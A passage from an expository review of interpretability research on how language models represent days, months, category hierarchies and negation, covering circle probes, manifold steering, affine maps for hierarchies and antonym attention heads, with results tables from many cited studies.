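The theory also predicts that the leading coordinates place stars on a sphere if how often two stars are mentioned together depends only on the angle between them in the sky. Storan and colleagues tested this on activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to their true positions. Most families of words have no such symmetry, so the theory does not apply to them. People and their fathers are one example.

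### Does the model compute with the circle?

Having a circle isn't enough to do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues asked three models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", choosing among the days or months:

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

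GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, although it represents both weekdays and months as circles. The two larger models did well on months but failed when the same kind of problem was written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

To test whether the larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed a day's position on the circle while the model ran. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle, replaced the day's position with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points throughout the disc in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The same test worked nearly as well on the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found.

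These results are good evidence that the model reads the day from the circle. They don't show how it then computes the answer, because it could read "Monday" from the circle and use a method that doesn't involve rotation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a method in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "what is six months after August?" For steps of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of its mistakes were on questions that required counting past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December.

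They located the calculation with interchange interventions, which swapped a few coordinates of the activations between prompts. An optimisation procedure chose the coordinates. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token of the question, just before the MLP block of layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, the success rate for starting months fell by about 80 percentage points and swaps of the answer itself began to work, so the block had evidently combined the month and the step. Probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, so the calculation was complete before the answer's circle appeared.

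Feucht and colleagues proposed that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. They tested this by moving the result of the calculation between calendar questions and ordinary sums.

Researchers ran the model on "6+8=" and inserted the coordinates for the answer into an unrelated question about months. If the model represents the calendar answer as a plain sum, it should then output February. At layer 18, these insertions produced the predicted month about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary questions about months. They succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks.

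They also inserted the result of "six months after August" into unrelated sums, where it should produce 14. More than 60% of these insertions gave the predicted number, counting outputs such as 114 for 14 as correct. The sums in calendar questions are small, so the model may never represent the hundreds digit. None of the insertions made the model output a month. Results from questions whose sums were 9 and 21 produced 9 and 21, although both stand for September. If the model had already reduced 21 to 9, the two would have been indistinguishable.

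The second test also helps explain the model's mistakes. When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the inserted result still gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into the right month (here June).

The model does the addition partly with decimal circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It represents a number by its position on each circle. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 8 is at 288°. Adding 6 turns it by 216° to 144°, which is the position of both 4 and 14. These two numbers have different positions on the circle with period 20. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles only on ordinary sums, then used them to change the answers to calendar questions. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from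 7 to 6 should change July to June. The edits worked, but they had to amplify the inserted signal to ten times its natural strength, so later layers may also use information outside the circles they edited.

In the layer-18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, perform most of this computation. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which performs addition on a circle with one period. The model also uses these neurons for calendar questions, though fewer of them.

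Each neuron in this block multiplies two weighted sums of the activation's entries. Such products are useful for adding angles, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting item from one sum and the number of steps from the other.

The model therefore splits the cyclic relation into two parts. "Six months after" becomes a fixed rotation on each of the decimal circles, and the return to the start of the year becomes a many-to-one relation, in which 2, 14 and 26 all map to February. Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers convert these numbers to months, or whether other models use the same method. They also tested only forward steps, so the model might handle questions such as "four months before July" differently.

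### Steering around the ring

If activations for the days lie on a curve, steering along that curve might work better than steering along the usual straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, such as Wednesday, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

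They then checked whether answers that are far apart in the activations are also far apart in the outputs. The table gives the correlations with distance along the output curve, including two tasks whose answers form a sequence instead of a cycle:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
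| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Next they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the probability shifted through the days in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. On an ideal circle, the straight line between two days that are three apart passes about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where the model's activations seldom lie.

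Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. Steering along the activation curve gave a total deviation of 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 along a straight line. They then searched for activations that would make the outputs change in order, and the path they found was much closer to the activation curve than a straight line was. They concluded that getting the geometry right matters more for steering than getting the direction right.

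Later the same year, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, questioned whether the parts of the curve between days mean anything. Seven averages determine only seven points, and the curve between them comes from the fitting method. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so a gradual change there may gradually change the probabilities even if the model never uses the points in between.

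They therefore steered at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and moved the activation around the ring in equal steps. The output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect on layer 28 between days as at the days. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The insensitive regions around the days extended inwards and outwards from the ring, forming the paper's "spokes". When they steered at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly. Both patterns also appeared with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so the choice of layer explains much of the disagreement.

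Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the gaps might represent time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early" moved it towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift when they varied the clock time, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted for a train by at most about a minute. Moving it equally far off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the ring.

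**Uncertainty between two days** didn't fill the gaps either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", making the two days equally likely moved the activation about a quarter of the way towards the centre, but its angle stayed close to one of the two days. This was clearest for days two or three apart, because the groups for neighbouring days overlapped.

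In **natural text**, Gupta and colleagues found that the words before a day shift the activations for all seven days by roughly the same vector. They took almost 50,000 short web excerpts that ended in a day and made seven versions of each, changing only the day. The activations for each day at first seemed widely scattered, but they fell into seven compact groups after the researchers subtracted this shift. A change of context is therefore close to a constant offset in this setting, even though no constant offset can represent a change of day.

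The evidence for seven separate states is strongest on time of day, where the steering test had a clear alternative for comparison. The sensitivity test is less conclusive, because researchers don't yet know why some regions of activation space are insensitive, or whether insensitivity reliably marks the activations that a model normally produces. Part of the pattern came from changes in the scores of the day names themselves, although the pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues removed those words from the possible outputs. Days are already discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities such as age or colour.

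### A vector for each pair of days

Both studies find that the days lie in calendar order around a loop, that this arrangement is not an artifact of plotting, and that steering along the loop near the output changes the answer smoothly. Their results differ on the points between the days. Neither result implies that straight-line steering misses its target, since the straight and curved paths end at the same activation.

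Adding the average activation for Friday minus the average for Tuesday can move a model's representation from Tuesday to Friday. The steering formula that Gupta and colleagues use reduces to this difference when the target is a day. In their tests on arithmetic questions, steering at the day's token gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14. By layer 22 this had stopped working, and steering at the position of the answer worked instead, reaching 83% in layer 31.

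This method uses 42 vectors, one for each ordered pair of different days, all calculated from seven averages. Choosing the right vector requires knowing which day the activation currently represents, but a single "next day" vector would have to work without that information.

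## How do models represent hierarchies?

Hierarchies contain no cycles, but they have other properties that exact constant offsets cannot represent. Many children share one parent, so if the same offset led from each child to that parent, all the siblings would have the same representation. Parents have parents of their own, and if the relation is transitive, the same offset must lead from a child to both its parent and its grandparent, which is possible only if the offset is zero. A child also inherits from every level above it because it is a member of each, and a direction can represent membership even if no fixed vector leads from child to parent.

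### A direction for each category

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what the vector for a category would have to look like. They studied the vectors that the readout stores, one for each token. They first *whitened* these vectors, recentring and rescaling them so that they varied equally in every direction. They adjusted the activations to match, so the model's probabilities stayed the same.

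They define the "animal" vector by what happens when we add it to the activation. Animal words must become more likely, but the relative probabilities of any two animals must not change, because otherwise the vector would partly mean "mammal" or "bird". Write g(y) for the whitened vector of word y. Adding a vector ℓ changes the gap between the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by ℓ·(g(dog) − g(sparrow)), which must be zero for the animal vector. Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with it. All other words share a dot product too, and a suitable choice of origin makes that one zero. With the right length, the vector for category w satisfies

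ℓ_w·g(y) = |ℓ_w|² if y belongs to w, and 0 if it does not.

For a small example, suppose mammals and birds are the only animals, and put the vector for "animal" at (2, 0), "mammal" at (2, 2) and "bird" at (2, −2). The dot products are then:

| Word | g(y) | With animal | With mammal | With bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| sparrow | (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| chair | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

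Adding the animal vector raises the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by 4 each, so the odds between them stay the same. To favour birds over mammals, we add the bird vector minus the mammal vector, (0, −4), which lowers "dog" by 8 and raises "sparrow" by 8.

The animal vector is at right angles to that difference, and also to mammal minus animal, (0, 2). Park and colleagues prove that both right angles occur in any hierarchy that has such vectors. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement, and the vector for "dog" adds another refinement to that. Each category therefore inherits its ancestors' vectors as parts of its own.

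They also prove that alternatives the model can vary freely, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a *simplex*, the simplest shape with one corner for each alternative (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). If mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no vector along it could make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammals and birds.

The same geometry rules out a constant offset from child to parent. In the example, the step from "mammal" to "animal" is (0, −2) and the step from "bird" to "animal" is (0, 2), so their average is zero. The paper also shows that the step from "mammal" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "organism". If both steps were the same vector v, then v·v = 0 and v would be zero. Moving up a level removes whatever distinguishes a category from its parent, and this differs between categories. A projection that drops the second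 coordinate, which is an affine map, removes it for both mammals and birds.

### Would random vectors look the same?

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small model, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that links English words to broader and narrower ones. Each category had at least 50 words. When they fitted a category's vector to 70% of its words, the remaining words scored close to the predicted value and random words scored close to zero. In a second test, adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors raised animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the balance between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. The change in that balance varied across individual pairs of mammals and reptiles, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The second test did not hold any words back.

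*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the claims about right angles and simplices. It reports that the same code produced the same right angles and simplices for five categories of random objects. Animal categories also produced these shapes when random numbers replaced the model's trained vectors. Words for joy were perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

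Whitening is part of the cause, because it pushes the vectors of different words towards right angles. With six tokens in six dimensions, it can make all six exactly perpendicular. Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains tokens a, b and c, and a subcategory, "lant", that contains only a. Give each token a vector of length 1 and let each category's vector be the average of its tokens. (The critique adds the tokens up instead, which breaks this particular equality.) Then

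blegg·lant = 1/3 and blegg·blegg = 3/9 = 1/3,

so lant minus blegg is perpendicular to blegg, although both categories are nonsense. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Simplices are even easier to get, since a few random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never line up.

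High dimension alone can't explain the right angle between a parent and the difference child minus parent, however, because the parent is part of both vectors. If the child and parent vectors c and p are perpendicular and equally long, (c − p)·p = −|p|², which gives a cosine of −0.71. Park and colleagues found cosines far from zero when they paired children with random parents. The nonsense example works because "lant" and "blegg" share a token. Similarly, every mammal word is also an animal word, and that overlap produced right angles even after Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors. To break the overlap, they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The cosines for the shuffled vectors then moved to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero.

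The simplices are therefore not evidence of anything the model learned, and neither are the two-dimensional plots of animals and mammals. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that the mammal words help define the animal axis, which almost determines where they appear in the plots. The test with separate samples is still evidence, because it shows that mammal words outside a sample resemble those inside it, and random vectors would not.

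Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace this resemblance to which words appear near each other. They use the same matrix M of word pairs that explains the circle of months, but assume that each entry depends on how far apart two words are on the WordNet tree. Suppose we give +1 to every word at one level of the animal branch and −1 to every word at the same level of the plant branch, then multiply by M. The two contributions cancel for words outside both branches, but not for animals, because they are closer to other animals than to plants. The contrast between animals and plants therefore becomes one of the strongest directions in the embedding, while contrasts lower down the tree, such as birds against fish, become weaker directions.

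Nava and Wyart found this coarse-to-fine order in word2vec-style embeddings and in Gemma 2B's stored vectors. They then computed vectors using only a curve fitted to how M falls with distance, and these vectors reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. The angles did not appear when they paired children with shuffled parents. A model can therefore acquire this geometry without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

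### Which concept includes the other?

The distance between two concepts on a tree is the same in both directions, so vectors can reflect it without showing which concept is broader. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this on mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. Gangloff built a vector for each of 201 concepts by averaging a model's activations over texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all concepts.

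A text about abelian groups is also about groups, so it should score higher on the "group" vector than a text about groups scores on the "abelian group" vector. Across four models, this held in only 54% to 59% of pairs, which was not distinguishable from chance. The vectors did reflect how far apart two concepts were, but so did simple word statistics. Gangloff also compared pairs of structures whose definitions differ by the same requirement, such as having inverses. The offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06, so adding the same requirement did not produce a constant offset either. Park and colleagues' right angles did not appear for these concepts, many of which have names several tokens long.

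The models nevertheless represent the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, and tested it on structures left out of its training. The hardest false statements were near misses, such as the claim that the symmetric group S₃ is an abelian group. The probe separated these from true statements with an AUROC of about 85% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 98% in one with 32 billion. A difference of means also worked (82% to 89%) when Gangloff took the activations at the object's name in questions about membership. The first set of vectors failed because of the texts and tokens used to compute them, so one failed vector is weak evidence that membership has no direction.

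"Animal" is a hypernym of "dog", meaning a broader term, and "beagle" is a *hyponym*, a narrower one. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) found that the two relations are not equally easy to detect and disrupt. They should be if the step up were a constant offset v, because the step down would then be −v. Diera and Scherp put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained linear probes to name the relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe at the best layer recognised 84% of hyponym pairs and 75% of hypernym pairs.

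They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that each probe relied on most. Inserting the features for either relation into unrelated pairs made the probe detect that relation. Removing them made the hyponym signal collapse, while the hypernym signal mostly survived, so the model seems to store hypernymy more redundantly. This is only mild evidence against a shared offset, because the two relations used different word pairs and Diera and Scherp measured the effects on the probe instead of on the model's output. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in static embeddings and three language models, which captured the direction of hierarchical relations poorly even where the relation itself was moderately predictable.

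### An affine map for each level

Park and colleagues' method covers only the last layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies middle layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, fits an affine map from a child's activation to its parent's activation at a later layer, using averaged Jacobians as Hernandez and colleagues did. For the prompt "Tokyo is part of" in Llama 3.1 8B, the map runs from the last token of "Tokyo" in layer 12 to the tokens of "Japan" in layer 21.

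Each level of each domain has its own map. Places have three: one from cities and towns to countries, one from countries to subregions such as Eastern Asia, and one from subregions to continents. People, organizations, organisms and research topics bring the total to 12 maps, each estimated from eight examples.

Sakata and colleagues then invert each map by subtracting b from the parent's activation and applying an approximate inverse of W. They average the results over the parent's children, which gives one vector for "part of Japan" in the same space as the children's activations. They predict a child's parent by choosing the vector whose dot product with the child's activation is largest. Their accuracy score therefore tests whether membership has a direction, which they use the affine map to find.

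The causal test subtracts the "part of France" vector from the activation for "Paris" at every layer and adds the "part of Germany" vector. The edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France".

To see whether the maps work beyond their training data, Sakata and colleagues held out whole branches of each tree. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. (Building the vector for a new parent still requires examples of its children.) They kept only facts that the model already knew. Llama 3.1 8B gave these averages over the five domains:

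| Method | Correct parent | Successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |
| Support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Average of the children's activations | 40% | 16% |

The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, did worse even though it was trained on some of the test data. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced a successful edit (0.14%). But the criterion for success is weak, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test on the same model, the new parent became the top answer 31% of the time.

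Sakata and colleagues also scored the predictions against shuffled parents from the same level, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.7%. They take this as evidence that the method matches individual children to their parents, rather than only telling lower levels from higher ones. But the control adds little, because they kept the fitted maps and gave every child a wrong parent, so a method that is right 75% of the time could score at most 25%. Fitting new maps to shuffled pairs would have been a harder test. The results on held-out branches are better evidence that the maps capture something general.

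The method can also identify the parent more reliably than it can change it. For organisms, it found the right parent in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time, but its edits succeeded only 12% of the time.

### Is there one "is a kind of" operation?

If models had a single operation for moving up a level, one map should serve for cities, footballers and finches alike. Sakata and colleagues tested this by sharing maps across levels, domains or both. The table gives the share of correct parents, followed by the share of successful edits:

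| Maps | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 66%, 36% | 78%, 53% | 75%, 48% | 68%, 31% |
| One per level | 69%, 38% | 78%, 53% | 80%, 49% | 63%, 31% |
| One per domain | 72%, 51% | 82%, 55% | 81%, 50% | 71%, 35% |
| One per domain and level | 75%, 56% | 84%, 57% | 81%, 47% | 74%, 35% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, sharing one map across all domains reduces the number of successful edits by over a third, while sharing one across the levels of a single domain reduces it only slightly. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions that affect behaviour depend more on the domain than on the level. In the other three models, however, the single map produces nearly as many successful edits as the twelve separate maps. The comparison puts shared maps at a disadvantage, because their training examples included facts the model hadn't learned.

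A shared matrix with thousands of rows and columns can still apply different operations to places and organisms, as long as their activations differ in separate directions. Two further results suggest that Llama 3.1 8B works this way. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and used it on another, it still often identified the right parent, but far fewer edits succeeded, and for some pairs of domains almost none did. The directions that the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within them. Fu and colleagues had similarly found earlier that animals and occupations needed different matrices in word embeddings.

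These experiments didn't test a constant offset, so they don't measure how badly one would do. But a constant offset is even more restricted than the single shared map.

### Do the ancestors follow?

Moving Tokyo to France should also move it to Western Europe and to Europe. Moving it to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and in Asia. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked the model about each ancestor separately. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, an ancestor that should change counted as changed if the new label beat the old one, and one that should stay counted as kept if it remained the top answer:

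| Example of the edit | Country | Subregion | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| Japan to Turkey | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| Japan to France | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

An edit that does nothing also keeps the ancestors that should stay the same, so the figures for kept ancestors don't show on their own that an edit works. Averaging the children's activations kept 86% to 87% of these ancestors but changed only 12% to 35% of those that should have changed. The edits from Linear Hierarchical Encoding made the required changes 30% to 45% of the time on average across all domains, depending on the model.

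In the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country. The model therefore probably didn't work out the continent from the new country, because then the continent would rarely have changed when the country did not. More likely, the vectors for "part of France" and "part of Japan" also differ along the directions for Europe and Asia, so swapping them shifts the representation at every level of the hierarchy at once. Park and colleagues' geometry has this property, since each category's vector contains those of its ancestors.

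Inheritance may therefore not require the model to move up the hierarchy. The activation for "Paris" can represent being in France and being in Europe along separate directions, so the model can read either one directly. Mapping the vector for France to the vector for Europe, however, requires removing whatever distinguishes France from other European countries. A single matrix can do this for many countries, but a constant offset cannot, because the part to remove differs for each country.

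## How do models compute negation and opposites?

Negation turns true into false and false into true, so no constant offset can represent it. Models still process many negated sentences correctly. In the early layers, the word "not" seems to add roughly the same vector whatever follows it. Later layers perform the negation, and their effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Negation, antonyms and alternatives

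*Logical negation* applies to whole statements. "Oslo is in Norway" is true, "Oslo is not in Norway" is false, and a second negation restores the original truth value. *Antonyms*, such as "hot" and "cold", are also opposites of each other, but "not hot" doesn't mean "cold", since water that isn't hot may be lukewarm.

In ordinary text, "not" often suggests a set of alternatives. Someone who says "that's not a violin" probably means that it is a viola or a cello, rather than something unrelated like a tax return. In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues explain that word vectors are poorly suited to logical negation because a word and its negation appear in very similar contexts. But the vectors are good at predicting alternatives, and the similarity between them fitted people's ratings of how plausible various alternatives were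 very well.

Finding an alternative to "violin" doesn't require an offset, because its nearest neighbours, excluding "violin" itself, are already good candidates. A model that names a cello when asked for something that isn't a violin may not have computed a swap.

### Attention heads that reverse a direction

An attention head reads a vector at one token, multiplies it by a fixed matrix W, and adds the result at another token. In some heads, W turns words into their opposites. We can find such heads by taking 54 pairs of opposites, multiplying the vector for each of the 108 words by W, and checking which of the 108 words the model's readout scores highest. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, one head in layer 9 gives the listed opposite for just over 60% of the words. Some of its errors are reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud" where the list has "quiet". Eleven of 13 models with 70 million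 to 3 billion parameters appear to have a head like this.

The matrix shows only what a head would add if it attended to the word. To test whether the model uses the head, we can replace the head's output with its average while the model completes a list of opposites. In the four models with the strongest antonym heads, this generally made the predictions much worse. In two of the four, no other single head had as large an effect.

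The eigenvalues of these matrices suggest that antonym heads work by reversing directions. In these heads, the largest eigenvalues (the factors by which W rescales its eigenvectors) are negative and have almost no imaginary part. A negative eigenvalue reverses a direction, while a large imaginary part would indicate a rotation. In the Pythia-1B head, these eigenvalues also have magnitudes close to 1, so the reversal barely changes the vector's length.

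This is what a swap requires. Suppose an affine map with matrix W and added vector c exchanges the words a and b:

Wf(a) + c = f(b)

Wf(b) + c = f(a)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

W(f(a) − f(b)) = −(f(a) − f(b)).

The difference between the two words is therefore an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue −1. A constant offset cannot swap two different points, because its W is the identity, whose eigenvalues are all +1. A reflection has eigenvalue −1 in one direction and +1 in all the others.

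Suppose "hot" is at (3, 1), "cold" at (3, −1), "tall" at (−3, 1) and "short" at (−3, −1). The first coordinate separates temperature from height, and the second shows which end of the scale a word is on. Multiplying the second coordinate by −1 maps each word to its opposite on the same scale.

Real antonym heads only resemble reflections. Besides reversing some directions, W has to convert vectors from the form used in early layers into the form the readout uses, which makes its eigenvalues harder to interpret. Attempts to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions have been inconclusive. Another head in Pythia-1B maps each word to others in the same category, so that "north" leads to "east" and "west" as well as "south". It lacks the large negative eigenvalues of antonym heads, which suggests that those eigenvalues are related to opposites in particular.

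### A negator that cannot undo itself

In *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025) tried to learn negation from a model's activations rather than look for it in the weights. They used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and about 15,000 pairs of sentences such as "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car". They trained a small nonlinear network, the Negator, to turn the activation for "buy" in the first sentence into the activation for "buy" in the second. Another network, the Affirmator, learned the reverse. None of the verbs in the test appeared in the training data.

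They also trained a classifier on BERT's own activations to recognise whether a verb was negated. The table shows how often the classifier labelled activations as negated before and after each network changed them.

| Original verb | Network applied | Classified as negated |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | None | 3.4% |
| Negated | None | 95.9% |
| Affirmative | Negator | 99.9% |
| Negated | Negator | 99.9% |
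| Negated | Affirmator | 0.1% |
| Affirmative | Affirmator | 0.2% |

The Negator left negated verbs negated, and the Affirmator left affirmative verbs affirmative. Each network therefore sets a verb's polarity instead of toggling it. If either were an involution, it would have reversed the polarity of these verbs.

Kletz and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's representation of negation is incomplete. A simpler explanation is that the Negator was given only affirmative verbs in training, so it never learned how to handle negated ones. A network of the same kind, trained in both directions at once, might well have learned to convert each form into the other. The result does show that learning to negate affirmative sentences doesn't automatically produce an operation that also works in reverse.

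The networks also changed more than polarity. When BERT's readout received the Negator's output, its top word matched the top word for the real negated activation 81.5% of the time (83.9% for the Affirmator). But the Negator lowered the activations' cosine similarity to their targets, from 0.96 for BERT's original affirmative activations to 0.79 for the Negator's outputs.

Applying the Negator repeatedly increased the damage. BERT often completes a negated sentence as if "not" were absent, so it predicts "dog" after "A beagle is not a type of". On one set of facts, 57.7% of its top predictions for negated sentences were the words that "not" had made false. Kletz and colleagues retrained the Negator for this task and applied it to these negated sentences. One application lowered the figure to 54.5% and five lowered it to 19.8%, but many of the new predictions were nonsense, such as "property"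 after "Birds cannot".

### Building "not gas" or suppressing "gas"

Newer models also make mistakes like BERT's. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six models of around 7 billion parameters on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It paired each prompt with an affirmative version that replaced "not" with "indeed". The 648 pairs came from 162 questions, each in four wordings. An answer counted as correct if the right word, such as "dog", scored higher than the wrong one, such as "frog".

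| Model | Accuracy with "indeed" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity to "not" | Accuracy with "not", late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

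*Sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which changing "indeed" to "not" shifts the scores towards the right answer for the negated prompt. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrong. In these models, "not" nearly always shifts the scores the right way, but it shifts them far enough to make the answer right only about half the time. Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't mean that the models are guessing. A model that ignored "not" would almost always choose the wrong answer, "frog" in this example, and score around 5%.

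Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, they let each token attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. This raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. They conclude that some late attention heads act as shortcuts, promoting words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negates it. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they tested on.

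They then compared two hypotheses about how the models get some negated prompts right. In *suppression*, the model raises the scores of animals in general and lowers those of amphibians. In *construction*, it builds a new vector for "not an amphibian" that raises the scores of words such as "mammal". There was earlier evidence for both. For example, Elhelo and Geva had found attention heads that encode pairs of antonyms and others that suppress the word they attend to.

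Neither suppression nor construction is a constant offset. Suppression subtracts a vector that depends on the concept, so "not gas" lowers "gas" and "not Europe" lowers "Europe". Construction also has to add a different vector for each concept.

The first step in computing negation looks like an offset. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention moves information about "not" to the concept that follows it. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at that concept whether it was negated. In a plot of the activations, a consistent direction separates the negated concepts from the others. Zhou and colleagues think it plausible that the activation for "not gas" at this point is the sum of a vector for "not" and one for "gas". Such a sum would mark "gas" as negated but wouldn't yet give the model an answer such as "solid".

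*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found, in each of three models, a single sparse autoencoder feature whose direction strongly controls whether a sentence is affirmative or negative in four languages. The feature in Gemma-3-4B responds to negation words themselves, the one in Llama-3.1-8B to words in negated contexts, and the one in Qwen3.5-9B to both. A direction can therefore represent the presence of negation, even though negating a statement's truth value isn't a constant offset.

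**The middle layers find alternatives.** When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention around layer 14 at the end of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. They applied the readout to the vectors these attention blocks add, to see which words the blocks raise and lower. The blocks raised "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

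To check this on the whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues had another language model label the ten most raised words in each of nine layers. For more than 80% of prompts, at least one word was related to the negated phrase ("solid" for "not gas"). Among the most lowered words, at least one was related to the original concept ("gas") for more than 30% of prompts. They conclude that models use both methods but rely more on construction. The evidence that both exist is stronger than the evidence for their relative importance, because one related word out of ninety was enough to count and many more words fit "not gas" than fit "gas".

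**The later MLP blocks turn this into an answer.** For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features like this for eight of them.

These prompts contain only one explicit "not", so the models never had to cancel one negation with another. The experiments also leave out words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody".

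### Comparing two statements

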